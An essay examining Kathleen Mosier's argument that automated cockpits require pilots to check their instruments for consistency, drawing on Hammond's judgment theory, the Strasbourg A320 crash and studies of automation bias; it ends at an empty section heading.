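# Kathleen Mosier on coherence and correspondence in judgment with automation

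## Hammond's two standards of judgment: accuracy and consistency

Kathleen Mosier is a psychologist at San Francisco State University who studies how pilots use automation. She argues that experts who work with highly automated systems must check whether their data agree with one another, because reading cues by intuition is no longer enough. Her vocabulary comes from Kenneth Hammond, a psychologist at the University of Colorado who worked for decades on the more general question of how to tell whether a judgment is good.

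Hammond recognised two standards of judgment. A judgment has *correspondence* if it is accurate, meaning that it matches the state of the world. It has *coherence* if it is logically consistent, both internally and with the data behind it. A judgment can be coherent but inaccurate. Suppose someone gives a coin a 0.9 probability of landing heads and a 0.1 probability of landing tails. The judgment is coherent because the probabilities add up to one, but it is inaccurate because a normal coin lands heads about half the time. Philip Dunwoody (2009), in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*, takes this example from the psychologist Jonathan Baron, who adds that perfectly accurate probabilities would also have to be coherent.

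Consistency and accuracy are less closely related in real judges, who are never perfect, and the strength of the relation seems to depend on the task. Dunwoody cites a study in which experts estimated the risks of sexually transmitted infections. Some of their estimates came close to the facts, while others contained large logical errors. In a golf-putting task, by contrast, a measure of the players' consistency correlated at 0.676 with a measure of their accuracy.

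### Brunswik's lens

The concern with correspondence goes back to Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception whose ideas Hammond extended to judgment in general. Brunswik pictured a person who wants to know something hidden and can observe only signs of it. *The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience* illustrates this with an observer guessing someone's age from cues such as wrinkles, grey hair or posture. Each cue is fallible, since some people go grey at thirty and others dye their hair. Brunswik drew the cues as a lens between the hidden fact and the judgment, and the diagram became known as the lens model.

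*Ecological validity* is Brunswik's term for how closely a cue tracks the thing it indicates. He expressed it as a correlation, so a cue with a validity of 1.0 would track that thing perfectly. *Ecological Validity and "Ecological Validity"* explains that Martin Orne later adapted the phrase to mean that laboratory findings hold in the real world, but Mosier uses it in Brunswik's sense. People cope with weak cues partly because the cues overlap, so one can substitute for another. In the *Brunswik Newsletter* in 2009, Hammond gave this as one reason why humans and other mammals see so well.

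Researchers in this tradition measure accuracy as the correlation between a person's judgments and the true values, and they break that correlation into parts. Hammond, Hamm and colleagues (1984), in *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition*, give the simplest form of the equation:

*accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ*

Here *Rₑ* is how well the cues predict the truth, *Rₛ* is how consistently the person applies their own weighting of the cues, and *G* is how well that weighting matches the cues' actual relationship to the truth. If these values are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 respectively, accuracy is about 0.5, because even a judge with sound knowledge loses accuracy when the cues are imperfect and the judge weighs them inconsistently.

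Consistency of this kind does not guarantee accuracy either. In the same newsletter, Robert Hamm and two colleagues described eight physicians who predicted how well a treatment would work for their patients, first from the ordinary clinical data and then with the results of an elaborate diagnostic procedure added. The extra results raised the physicians' consistency from 0.52 to 0.77. Their accuracy went from 0.36 to 0.34, a drop that Hamm thought was probably not statistically significant but was certainly no improvement. The physicians had given the new results far more weight than they deserved.

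### Two research traditions, two verdicts

In books of 1996, 2000 and 2007, Hammond argued that psychologists disagreed about human competence largely because they were judging people by different standards. In their heuristics-and-biases programme, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky typically gave people word problems and compared their answers with the rules of logic and probability. People often failed, and the programme became known for its list of systematic errors. Brunswik's followers compared judgments with events in the world and formed a higher opinion of human competence. So did Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues, who studied how well simple rules of thumb work in real environments.

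*Introduction to the special issue* (Dunwoody, 2009) quotes at length from Hammond's 1996 book, in which he observed that correspondence researchers rarely ask whether the thinking behind an accurate judgment was rational. Coherence researchers do ask whether the thinking was rational, even where no test of accuracy exists. By 2007 Hammond was claiming that the field could not get out of its "current disarray" without recognising both standards.

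Dunwoody tested the claim on research about base rates, the background frequencies of events. In a well-known experiment, Kahneman and Tversky gave people a short description of a man and asked them to judge whether he was a lawyer or an engineer. Telling them how many lawyers and engineers were in the group hardly changed their answers, although it should have under Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. By the standard of coherence, then, people neglect base rates.

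Dunwoody and two colleagues then ran experiments in which people earned points for correct predictions and learned from experience how much to rely on the base rate and on a specific cue. People made the choice the base rate favoured 56% of the time when it had been stable during training, and 37% when it had fluctuated. In a further experiment, the researchers made one source of information more rewarding in the long run. People followed the base rate in 69% of choices when that earned them more, and in 26% when it earned them less. They were clearly sensitive to base rates when these helped them predict. However, the experiments changed the task as well as the standard of judgment, and the same kind of experience did not improve people's answers to related word problems.

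Dunwoody judges Hammond "essentially correct", with two reservations. One is that Hammond classified whole schools of researchers when he should have classified their criteria. Kahneman and Tversky's programme includes much work on whether stated probabilities match real frequencies, which tests correspondence, and Brunswik's followers routinely calculate *Rₛ*, which measures consistency. This criticism seems right, and the lens model equation supports it.

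The other reservation is that the scheme is incomplete. It does not distinguish a person's agreement with their own other beliefs from their agreement with a norm such as Bayes's theorem, which they may never have heard of. It also omits pragmatism, the third of the main philosophical theories of truth, which judges a belief by whether it helps someone reach their goals. An error can be useful if the opposite error would do more harm.

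### Intuition and analysis

Coherence and correspondence are standards for a judgment, and readers easily confuse them with intuition and analysis, which are ways of thinking. *Analysis* is conscious, step-by-step thinking that a person can retrace and defend. *Intuition* yields an answer without such steps. Either way of thinking can serve either standard. Someone aiming for accuracy can estimate a stranger's age at a glance or work it out from the date of a school photograph. Someone judging a story's consistency may feel at once that it is inconsistent, or may write down its claims and find the contradiction. Dunwoody credits Mosier with helping to clarify the difference between the standards and the ways of thinking. Mosier also uses "coherence" for the strategy of checking that all relevant indicators agree, and "correspondence" for the strategy of judging the world from fallible cues.

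Hammond placed thinking on a scale from intuition to analysis, with mixtures of the two in between, instead of dividing it into two kinds as was usual. He called this scale the *cognitive continuum*. Intuitive thinking is fast and largely unconscious, combines cues by something like averaging, and leaves people more confident in their answer than in their method. Analytical thinking is slow and controlled, follows a principle specific to the task, and leaves people more confident in their method. Hammond called the mixtures *quasirationality*, or common sense. He explained in the newsletter that the name refers to thinking that approaches rationality but falls short of it.

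Tasks fall on a similar scale. A task tends to induce intuition if it presents many overlapping cues at once, people must gauge them by eye, and no rule exists for combining them. A task with a few instrument readings and a known formula tends to induce analysis. Hammond and his colleagues chose the word "induce" to avoid implying that a task dictates how people think, since a person short of time may treat an analytical problem intuitively.

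### The highway engineers

The main test of these ideas is a study of 21 expert highway engineers. Hammond, Robert Hamm, Janet Grassia and Tamra Pearson described it in their 1984 technical report and published it in a journal as *Direct comparison of the efficacy of intuitive and analytical cognition in expert judgment* (1987). Earlier research had usually compared people's intuition with a formal model that had all the right information and made no mistakes, so intuition could at best tie with the model. Hammond and his colleagues wanted to compare a person's intuition with the same person's analysis, including any mistakes in the analysis.

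Each engineer spent about 20 hours on the project and judged the beauty, safety and traffic capacity of forty stretches of two-lane rural road in Colorado. Judging beauty should induce intuition, since no formula for it exists. Engineers routinely calculate capacity, so that task should induce analysis. Safety should fall between the two, because engineers agree on what matters, such as lane width, but have no set equation. The engineers did each task in three ways: from film strips of the road, from bar graphs of its features, and by writing a formula that would apply to all such roads. They spent about a minute on each film strip and 19 seconds on each bar graph. Writing a formula usually took most of an hour.

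The researchers scored each task for how strongly it should induce analysis, and each engineer's performance for how analytical it was. The two scores rose together for 19 of the 21 engineers, with an average correlation of about 0.5. The form of display affected the engineers' thinking at least as much as the subject they were judging did. This result matters for Mosier's later criticism of cockpit displays.

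Analysis was not always more accurate. The table shows how many engineers made more accurate judgments from film strips or bar graphs than with their own formulas. The last column shows the number after a statistical correction for slips and inconsistency.

| Task | Standard of accuracy | Formula beaten | Formula beaten, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | Ratings by 91 citizens | 3 of 21 | 14 of 21 |
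| Safety | Accident rate over seven years | 11 of 21 | 12 of 21 |
| Capacity | Standard highway manual | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Hammond and his colleagues had also predicted that engineers would do best when their thinking suited the task, but the evidence for this is weaker. On average, accuracy fell as the mismatch between thinking and task grew, but the pattern was clear only for capacity. For safety it was no better than chance, and for beauty it was reversed. 18 of the 21 engineers judged beauty most accurately with a formula, although that task was supposed to favour intuition.

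The researchers' explanation is persuasive, though they arrived at it after the fact. The engineers had never calculated beauty and knew no better method than adding up the factors. The citizens' ratings also happened to behave like a weighted sum, which a formula applies consistently. The formulas may also have benefited from being written last, after every engineer had seen the same roads twice.

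### Why analysis fails differently

The study also shows how the two kinds of thinking go wrong. One engineer meant to give the less important features in his safety formula a weight of .08 but wrote .8 instead, which made them count most. His answers were off by an average of 44 on a scale he had meant to run from 0 to 32. Another put an extra minus sign in his capacity formula, and his answers correlated at –0.57 with the true values. After the researchers corrected that sign and a smaller mistake, the correlation was 0.88, and he went from the worst performer on the task to the best.

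An analytical procedure is a chain of exact steps. If every step is right, the answer is exactly right or close to it, but a single slip carries through all the later steps. Intuition combines many overlapping cues, so misreading one makes only a modest difference to the overall judgment. A person who guesses the height of a tree by eye will usually be out by a metre or two. Someone who calculates it from the length of its shadow may be right to within a few centimetres, but will be far out if they misplace a decimal point. Intuitive errors therefore form a bell curve, while analytical errors cluster tightly around zero, with a few very far away.

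The highway study supports this account mainly through such individual cases. Its overall score for analytical thinking included a peaked pattern of errors as one sign of analysis, so the score is not independent evidence that analysis produces the pattern.

### The 2007 symposium and the special issue

Dunwoody organised a symposium on Hammond's claim at the Brunswik Society's annual meeting in Long Beach, California, in November 2007. The programme lists five talks (Brunswik Society, 2007). Four covered the origin of the distinction, its place in judgment research, medicine, and engineering design, and Mosier gave the fifth, "Searching for coherence in a correspondence world". Hammond gave the commentary. Baron, the editor of *Judgment and Decision Making*, then invited Dunwoody to put together a special issue. It appeared in March 2009 with eight papers, five of them based on the talks.

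One contributor, Konstantinos Katsikopoulos, argued that making engineering decisions more coherent does not guarantee that they correspond better to the facts. Mosier thought the connection did hold in the modern cockpit. She argued that engineers have built it so that coherence is the pilot's main way to achieve correspondence.

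## Mosier's argument: why automated cockpits call for consistency checks

Early pilots flew mostly by what they could see outside. Airmail pilots followed railway tracks, using one landing light slanted downwards to see them at night. They avoided cloud and unbroken darkness, where their senses could mislead them. Instruments gradually made it possible to fly in those conditions. An artificial horizon showed whether the wings were level, and other instruments gave height and speed. The crew of a Boeing 777 can now read their exact position from a display and the severity of a storm from colour radar, without seeing the ground.

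Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls the automated cockpit a *hybrid ecology*, a work setting that combines reliable electronic systems with an uncertain physical and social world. Engineers have removed most of the uncertainty from the electronic systems, but weather, traffic and other people are as unpredictable as before. Pilots have to combine information from both.

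She had been developing the idea for some years. Mosier (2002), in *Automation and cognition*, wrote about maintaining coherence in the electronic cockpit. Mosier (2007), in *Myths of ‘Naturalistic’ Decision Making in Aviation*, used the argument against researchers who trusted expert intuition. She had presented an earlier version of that paper at their conference in 2005.

### The argument in steps

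Mosier does not number her steps, but the 2009 argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Instruments have replaced most outside cues. Modern pilots spend little time looking out of the window or handling the controls, and in bad weather there may be nothing outside to see.
2. The instruments are so reliable that their ecological validity approaches 1.0. A reading is no longer a clue to the aircraft's height but very nearly the height itself.
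3. The systems behind the readings are hard to follow. A simple-looking display covers layers of data whose meaning changes with the operating mode and the phase of flight, and designers often bury the data that a pilot would need to retrace what a system did.
4. Accuracy is still the goal, because the aircraft has to miss the mountain. However, pilots often cannot check accuracy directly. Their main route to it is to check that the indicators agree with one another and with what the situation calls for.
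5. Checking for agreement requires analysis. Pilots must read numbers and text, work out what each figure means in the current mode, and compare it with what they expected. Electronic settings are also discrete. An autopilot is in one mode or another, with nothing in between, so a small misreading can produce a very large error.

Mosier does not use the lens model equation, but it helps show why she thinks the pilot's task has changed. In the earlier example, perfect instruments would raise *Rₑ*, the predictive value of the cues, to 1.0, and accuracy would rise from about 0.5 to 0.72. All the remaining loss of accuracy would come from the person misunderstanding the readings or using them inconsistently.

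This also explains how pilots can make serious mistakes even when readings are almost perfectly valid. A reading is valid only for someone who knows which mode the system is in, because the number's meaning depends partly on the mode.

### Two senses of coherence

Coherence, as Mosier uses the term, depends on the domain. To achieve it, pilots must know which data are relevant, use all of them, and see whether the engine readings, flight mode and position make sense together. Most research on judgment instead defines coherence as obeying the rules of logic and probability, which are the same in every domain.

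A judgment can be coherent in one sense but not the other. Suppose a pilot who hasn't looked at the mode indicator gives a 0.9 probability that the approach is set up correctly and a 0.1 probability that it is not. That judgment is coherent in the usual sense, but it fails Mosier's test because the pilot ignored relevant data. Another pilot might check every relevant instrument without forming a probability. Mosier takes her definition from Hammond and adds the requirement that the data be complete, but she doesn't mention the difference. Findings about one kind of coherence therefore do not automatically apply to the other.

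### The Strasbourg crash

Mosier's main example is the crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 on the evening of 20 January 1992. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the aircraft was flying from Lyon to Strasbourg with 96 people on board. It was approaching at night and in cloud when it hit a mountain 10.5 nautical miles from the runway, killing 87 people. The crew had planned a different approach but changed their plan when the controller warned them of a delay.

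The FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, the US aviation regulator's account of the accident, explains the likely confusion. The autopilot panel had one window and one knob for two descent modes, and a button switched between them. In flight path angle mode, "–3.3" meant a slope of 3.3 degrees below the horizontal, and in vertical speed mode, "–33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The captain had briefed a 3.3-degree approach, but the aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet per minute.

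An aircraft's rate of descent is its ground speed multiplied by the tangent of the slope. At an assumed 150 knots, or about 15,190 feet per minute, an aircraft on a 3.3-degree slope (tangent 0.0577) should descend at about 880 feet per minute. The actual rate was nearly four times as high.

The crew could have noticed the mismatch in several ways. The active mode appeared next to the number in the window, and each pilot's main flight display also showed the mode and the selected value. The crew could also have compared their altitude with their distance from the radio beacon at Strasbourg. The altitudes in the last row of the table come from RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, a synopsis by a computing research group at Bielefeld University. The slopes and the 880 feet per minute are based on an assumed speed of 150 knots.

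| Indication | Intended approach | Probable setting and actual descent |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the window | –3.3 | –33 |
| Active mode | Flight path angle | Vertical speed |
| Rate of descent | About 880 ft/min | About 3,300 ft/min |
| Slope | 3.3° | About 12° |
| Altitude nine nautical miles from the beacon | About 4,300 ft | 2,620 ft |

The entries in the right-hand column are all consistent with one another. An aircraft in vertical speed mode with –33 selected should descend at 3,300 feet per minute, and this one did. But the instruments were inconsistent with the approach the captain had briefed. Comparing the displays only with one another would not have revealed the error, so Mosier's argument depends on the second half of her definition, that the indicators must also agree with what should be present in the situation.

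The crew had about 45 seconds to notice the excessive descent. After 30 seconds the captain remarked that they needed to watch it, and 15 seconds later an automatic voice announced that they were 200 feet above the ground. Only 162 of the captain's 8,806 flying hours were on the A320, but he was capable of spotting such a descent. Seven weeks earlier, on another A320, he had seen the rate reach 5,000 feet per minute and had overridden the autopilot.

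Mode confusion is also only the probable cause. The investigators judged it "quite probable" that the crew misunderstood or mis-set something and "very improbable" that the control panel was faulty, but they could not prove either. According to the FAA, they also found that the two pilots, who had never flown together, communicated badly, left out required callouts and concentrated on lining up with the runway. The crash supports Mosier's claim that a coherence error can kill, but poor teamwork may explain why nobody caught the error.

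The commission thought that the design of the controls could also have contributed to the accident, according to the Aviation Safety Network, which keeps a database of air crashes. Within a month of the crash, the French authorities had warned airlines about confusing the two modes, the commission noted in its recommendations. The display later changed to show "–3300" in full.

Air Inter's A320s also had no ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft gets dangerously close to terrain. The airline had taken part in trials in the 1970s but was put off by the number of false alarms. The system checks the aircraft's position against the ground, so in Hammond's terms it tests correspondence. In the United States, accidents in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground averaged 2.8 a year in the five years before 1975. After airlines installed the system, there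 were never more than two a year in the period the FAA describes. Consistency checks by pilots are evidently not the only practical way to achieve accuracy.

### When instruments agree and are wrong

The weakest point in Mosier's argument is the step from coherence to accuracy. If two displays draw on the same faulty sensor, they will agree and both be wrong, so comparing them will make a pilot more confident without revealing the error.

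Suppose each of two altitude displays is wrong on one flight in a thousand. If their faults are independent, both will be wrong on one flight in a million, and even then they will probably show different wrong altitudes. If all the faults come from a sensor that both displays depend on, they will be wrong together on one flight in a thousand.

| Source of the faults (illustration) | Flights per million on which both displays are wrong |
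|---|---|
| All independent | 1 |
| One in ten shared | About 101 |
| All shared | 1,000 |

Even if only a tenth of the faults are shared, joint failures become about a hundred times more common than they would be with independent faults. The value of a consistency check therefore depends more on whether the indicators could fail for the same reason than on how many of them agree. Pilots cannot see this from the displays, so they have to know how the system works or rely on engineers to have kept the sources separate.

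Mosier's argument withstands this objection only if the instruments are accurate. She says that validity approaches 100% because the technology is highly reliable, and that pilots must be able to assume that their instruments show the aircraft's true altitude and course. If that assumption is correct, most of the remaining errors will come from how pilots set and read their instruments, and consistency checks can catch many of those. But agreement among inaccurate instruments doesn't make their readings correct. She also expects competent pilots to understand the limits of their systems, which should include knowing which indicators are connected.

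Mosier acknowledges other limits to her argument. Perfectly consistent instrument readings don't make a landing safe if a truck has stalled on the runway. Smoke or an odd sound may reveal more about a fault than the displays do. Pilots often alternate between coherence and correspondence, setting up a landing on the instruments and then looking outside to see whether everything "looks right". Sometimes they divide the work, with one pilot watching the runway and the other the instruments.

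Her most dramatic exception is a United Airlines DC-10 that lost all its hydraulics in 1989. Hydraulic pressure moves an aircraft's control surfaces, so the crew could no longer steer in the normal way, and checking could not make the systems consistent again. They controlled the aircraft by varying the thrust of the remaining engines and watching how it responded. Mosier describes this as falling back on intuitive correspondence. The crew did rely on correspondence, but it is more doubtful that they did so intuitively, because pilots did not practise flying a DC-10 without hydraulics and the crew had to work out much of the technique as they went.

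### Does incoherence cost anything?

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, challenge the general belief that coherence makes people better off. They use "coherence" in its usual sense, not Mosier's. One standard argument for coherence, the "money pump", is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A should be willing to pay for each swap, so a trader could keep selling them swaps until their money ran out. Arkes and colleagues looked through 107 articles and found no one to whom this had happened.

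They also looked for evidence that people lose money through preference reversals, in which they choose one lottery but put a higher price on another. Only four of 1,036 articles tested this. In those four, exploiting people's inconsistency substantially reduced either the reversals or the losses. In one experiment, the reversal rate fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds. Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence for costs does not show that there are none.

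More coherent judgments may not be more accurate either. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, about prostate cancer screening. The consistency of their probability estimates had zero correlation with accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

These findings do not refute Mosier, because nothing connected the economists' estimates to the facts the way working sensors connect a cockpit display to an aircraft's altitude. Arkes and colleagues accept that coherence can be useful in particular environments. They describe fish that watch their rivals fight, infer which are stronger, and avoid fights they would lose. Mosier likewise argues that engineers have built an environment in which consistency is useful. But she cannot support this claim by assuming that coherent people generally do better.

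One of their objections does apply to Mosier's argument. Comparing every pair among *n* items takes *n*(*n* – 1)/2 comparisons, so 20 cockpit readings would take 190 comparisons and 40 would take 780. No one can make that many during an approach. Pilots need to know which few comparisons matter, and Mosier leaves open how they can do enough analysis without becoming overloaded.

### The dispute over expert intuition

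Mosier's argument also conflicted with naturalistic decision making, a school that studies how experienced people make decisions in real settings. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) defines the school's subject as decisions that knowledgeable people must make in real time, under changing conditions and with unclear goals. Hammond attended the 1989 workshop that led to the book and wrote one of its chapters.

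The school's best-known theory is the *recognition-primed decision model*, which the psychologist Gary Klein developed from studies of fire commanders. Kahneman and Klein (2009) report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the researchers had expected commanders under time pressure to compare just two options, but found that the commanders usually considered only one. A commander recognised the kind of fire, thought of a plausible response and imagined carrying it out. If it seemed likely to work, he acted; otherwise he adjusted it or moved on to the next idea.

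Mosier thought aviation researchers were too reassured by such findings. Her "myths" include the beliefs that expert intuition is sufficient in a modern cockpit, that analysis has no place in expert decisions under changing conditions, and that "intuitive" displays can make analysis unnecessary. Unlike a fire commander, who reads smoke and flames, a pilot reads figures whose meaning depends on the automation's mode.

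Klein's school can reply that its model never excluded analysis. Kahneman and Klein point out that an expert thinks of an action through recognition but imagines its consequences deliberately. They also regard the ability to notice that a situation is abnormal as a mark of real expertise.

Klein (2015), in *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making*, counts detailed mental models of equipment as part of intuition. He describes a Navy pilot who lost all electrical power at night shortly after takeoff and still landed on the aircraft carrier. When the pilot told this story to a class, the others suggested remedies but often stopped mid-sentence when they realised that how the system was connected ruled them out. They agreed that they had learned more about the system this way than from memorising a wiring diagram. Pilots with this kind of knowledge might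 notice an inconsistency without going through a checklist.

Mosier's own premises support this reply. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people develop reliable intuition only where the cues are valid and they get enough practice with prompt, clear feedback. A cockpit whose readings have a validity close to 1.0 easily meets the first condition. It may fail the second, because pilots rarely see a serious mode error and may discover one only seconds before impact. Kahneman and Klein also warn that people's confidence often depends on the consistency of their information rather than its quality, which supports Mosier's concern about false coherence. In her simulator studies, pilots remembered seeing signs that confirmed an engine fire, though those signs had never appeared.

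The two sides are closer than Mosier's strongest wording suggests. In the abstract of her 2009 paper, Mosier claims that intuitive tactics "do not work in the electronic world", which is too sweeping. In the paper itself she argues, more defensibly, that careful scrutiny must supplement or replace intuition, and that experts must know when to switch. The remaining disagreement is largely about the remedy. Klein would give pilots richer experience so that they recognise trouble sooner, and he suggests that trying too hard to prevent errors through analysis could backfire. Mosier would prompt pilots to analyse, because at Strasbourg the right and wrong settings differed visibly by little more than a decimal point and a mode label.

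## What studies of pilots found

The studies behind Mosier's argument span more than a decade. The most direct test came late in that period, in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Mosier, Sethi and colleagues, 2007). In that study, 93 regional airline pilots looked up information before making a diagnosis and a decision in each of six scenarios. The researchers varied the time pressure, whether the information conflicted, and whether the first item came from automation or another source.

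The pilots treated conflicting information as a reason to investigate, as Mosier thinks they should. They took longer, looked up more information and double-checked more of it. Under time pressure they searched much less thoroughly, missed relevant facts and made less accurate diagnoses. These effects were worse when the information conflicted, which is when the pilots most needed to investigate.

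The pilots' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, and those who had looked up more information were less confident. Feeling certain was therefore a poor sign that they had searched enough. Pilots who already felt sure may have stopped looking, or further searching may have turned up complications.

Starting with an automated item unexpectedly made no difference on any measure. If pilots trusted automated information more than other information, those who started with it should have searched less. One possible explanation is that the task was explicitly to search for information, whereas in flight a pilot can respond to an alert without looking anything up.

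For Mosier, a coherent judgment must be both complete and consistent, and this study mainly measured completeness. A pilot could look up every relevant fact and still combine them inconsistently. The link between searching and accuracy is also partly built into such a task, because nobody can reliably diagnose a fault without the facts that identify it. Pilots in a hurry have less time to think as well as to search, so missed information may not explain all the lost accuracy.

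### Automation bias and the false engine fire

Most of the earlier experiments concerned *automation bias*, in which people use an automated cue as a shortcut instead of searching vigilantly for information. It can lead to an *omission error*, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it, or a *commission error*, in which a person follows an automated instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

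In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied experienced airline pilots in a simulator that reproduced part of their work in a modern cockpit. During the flight, an automated message reported an engine fire, but none of the other signs of a fire appeared.

Pilots who shut down the engine later justified the decision by recalling several confirming indicators that had never appeared. Mosier calls this *phantom memory* and treats it as a case of false coherence, in which people see a consistent picture they expect, although the data do not show it. However, the pilots gave these accounts afterward, when they had to explain why they had shut down a sound engine. They may have perceived a consistent picture at the time, or they may have acted on the alert alone and falsely remembered the other indicators later.

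Shutting down the engine may have been a reasonable precaution even if the alert was probably false, because a real fire could destroy the aircraft and an airliner can usually keep flying with one engine shut down. The phantom memories are stronger evidence of poor checking than the shutdowns, because the pilots were wrong about what they had seen.

### What an unreliable aid adds and costs

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago who worked with Mosier, measured how much of the problem comes from the automation itself. In *Automation*, a 1998 report to NASA, she describes an experiment with 80 students. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that displayed messages about events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and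 map were always right.

The aid failed to flag six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unflagged events, compared with 0.18 among students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct readings were on the same screen.

Even so, the aid improved the students' overall scores. The middle row of the table is the difference between the other two.

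| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 events on which the aid was wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the aid, students gave about 0.13 more correct responses per event when it was right and about 0.52 fewer per event when it was wrong. If their behavior had stayed the same, the aid would have stopped helping once it was wrong about a fifth of the time. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but in a cockpit some are more serious than others.

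### Whether people look at the other evidence

People who make commission errors may never look at contrary evidence, or may look at it and discount it. Skitka tried to separate these possibilities with written scenarios. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. They made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges.

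The students usually followed the more reliable source. On a scale from –1 for always following the gauges to +1 for always following the computer, they averaged 0.01. Another 69 students, who imagined a similar problem in a car, averaged –0.01. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they don't check the other evidence. The conclusion is plausible, but the scenarios gave students both sources and their exact reliability, while a pilot has to find the evidence and judge how reliable it is.

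Skitka also pointed out that the aid in the earlier experiments always recommended an action, while the gauges generally indicated doing nothing or something different. Some commission errors could therefore reflect a preference for action, which could also explain responses to the false engine fire.

*Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making* (Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu, 2012), a report on the planned modernisation of US air traffic management, cites research by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens on pilots who failed to detect inappropriate modes. The pilots had often looked directly at the mode display when the problem occurred, but they did not know the system well enough to recognise that anything was wrong.

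The same report cites a 1996 analysis of errors in pilots' awareness of their situation. It found that pilots frequently overlooked or misinterpreted important cues, but less often failed to combine the information they had. This suggests that finding and understanding each reading may be a bigger problem than comparing readings. Mosier's definition of coherence covers all these steps, but the evidence is thinnest for comparing readings.

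### Accountability

If people skip checks to save effort, they might check more when they expect to justify their decisions. Mosier and her colleagues tested this in the 1998 pilot study. They told one group of pilots to expect monitoring, evaluation and an interview in which they would have to justify how they used the automation. They told the other group that the data-collection computer had broken down, and they turned off the monitors and pointed the video camera away. The two groups' performance did not differ significantly.

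However, pilots who said on a questionnaire afterwards that they had felt more accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer omission errors. An earlier paper, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), had also emphasised people who saw themselves as accountable.

Imposed accountability did work with students. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick made some students feel accountable for their accuracy or overall performance in a computerised flight task. These students made fewer errors of both kinds, and students who checked more made fewer errors. The accountable students took no longer to respond, so the extra checking added little time in this simple task.

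The pilot data do not establish Mosier and colleagues' conclusion that accountability helps professional pilots only if they internalise it. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, even if feeling accountable doesn't cause the checking. Because the questionnaire came after the flight, pilots who remembered checking carefully may also have described themselves as more accountable. A simpler explanation for the null result is that airline pilots already feel responsible for their flying, so an interview adds little, whereas students in a laboratory have less reason to care.

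### Second crew members, prompts and training

An airliner normally has two pilots, so one might catch what the other misses. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and 96 in pairs. The co-pilots helped monitor events while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

Some students heard that they *could* verify the aid's instructions, and others that they *must*. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half of all the students saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction from the aid.

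Neither the second person nor the "Verify" prompt made a significant difference to either kind of error. The training about errors did reduce commission errors:

| Instructions to students | Average commission errors out of six |
|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 |
| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Must verify, with training about both kinds of error | 2.59 |

The trained students made about a third fewer commission errors than those told only that they could verify the automation's directives. None of the instructions reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six overall. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). According to a 1998 conference abstract, the training reduced omission errors instead, but the averages in Skitka's report support the 2000 paper.

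The difference makes sense because a message from the aid gives a trained person something definite to check, while an event the aid misses produces no message. To avoid omission errors, people have to keep looking when nothing prompts them to. Consistency checks in the cockpit depend on the same habit, since a mode error may not set off an alarm.

NASA ran a parallel simulation with professional pilots in two-person crews. Automation bias and the phantom memories of the engine fire both persisted. The best predictors of performance were how the pilots had done on a control flight and how important each event was. As Skitka noted, the simulation had no comparison group of pilots flying alone, so it cannot show whether a second pilot helps. The student experiment did make that comparison, but its co-pilots were untrained, while airline crews learn procedures for cross-checking each other.

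### Experience and reliance

In the 1998 study, more experienced pilots showed more automation bias. Mosier and colleagues also cite a 1994 study by Riley, in which experienced pilots were more likely than students to keep relying on automated systems after the systems had failed.

By contrast, they report that in several other fields, experienced decision makers spend more time than novices looking for and attending to relevant cues. Both findings could be true. People learn from experience where the important information is, but after years with equipment that almost never fails, they also learn that checking it rarely reveals a problem. That lesson is correct on most flights, so the habit of not checking is hard to unlearn.

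The link between experience and automation bias is only a correlation, and experienced pilots may also differ from others in age, training or previous aircraft. Still, it is evidence against the idea that flying more hours will by itself teach pilots to check for coherence.

### What pilots wrote in incident reports

Jacobson and Mosier (2004) studied the strategies pilots mentioned in incident reports. For traffic problems in good visibility, pilots tended to describe intuitive correspondence strategies, such as reacting to a pattern of cues. For equipment problems, they were more likely to describe checking and cross-checking indicators to diagnose the problem.

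This fits Hammond's claim that different tasks tend to induce different ways of thinking, and it suggests that pilots already switch strategies to some extent. But the difference may partly reflect the events the pilots were describing. A pilot who has avoided another aircraft will describe seeing it, and a pilot with a faulty engine will list the instruments. The reports also depend on memory, and the false engine fire showed that pilots can confidently remember evidence that was never there. Even accurate reports would not show whether one strategy worked better than the other in the same situation.

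### How far the studies test the framework

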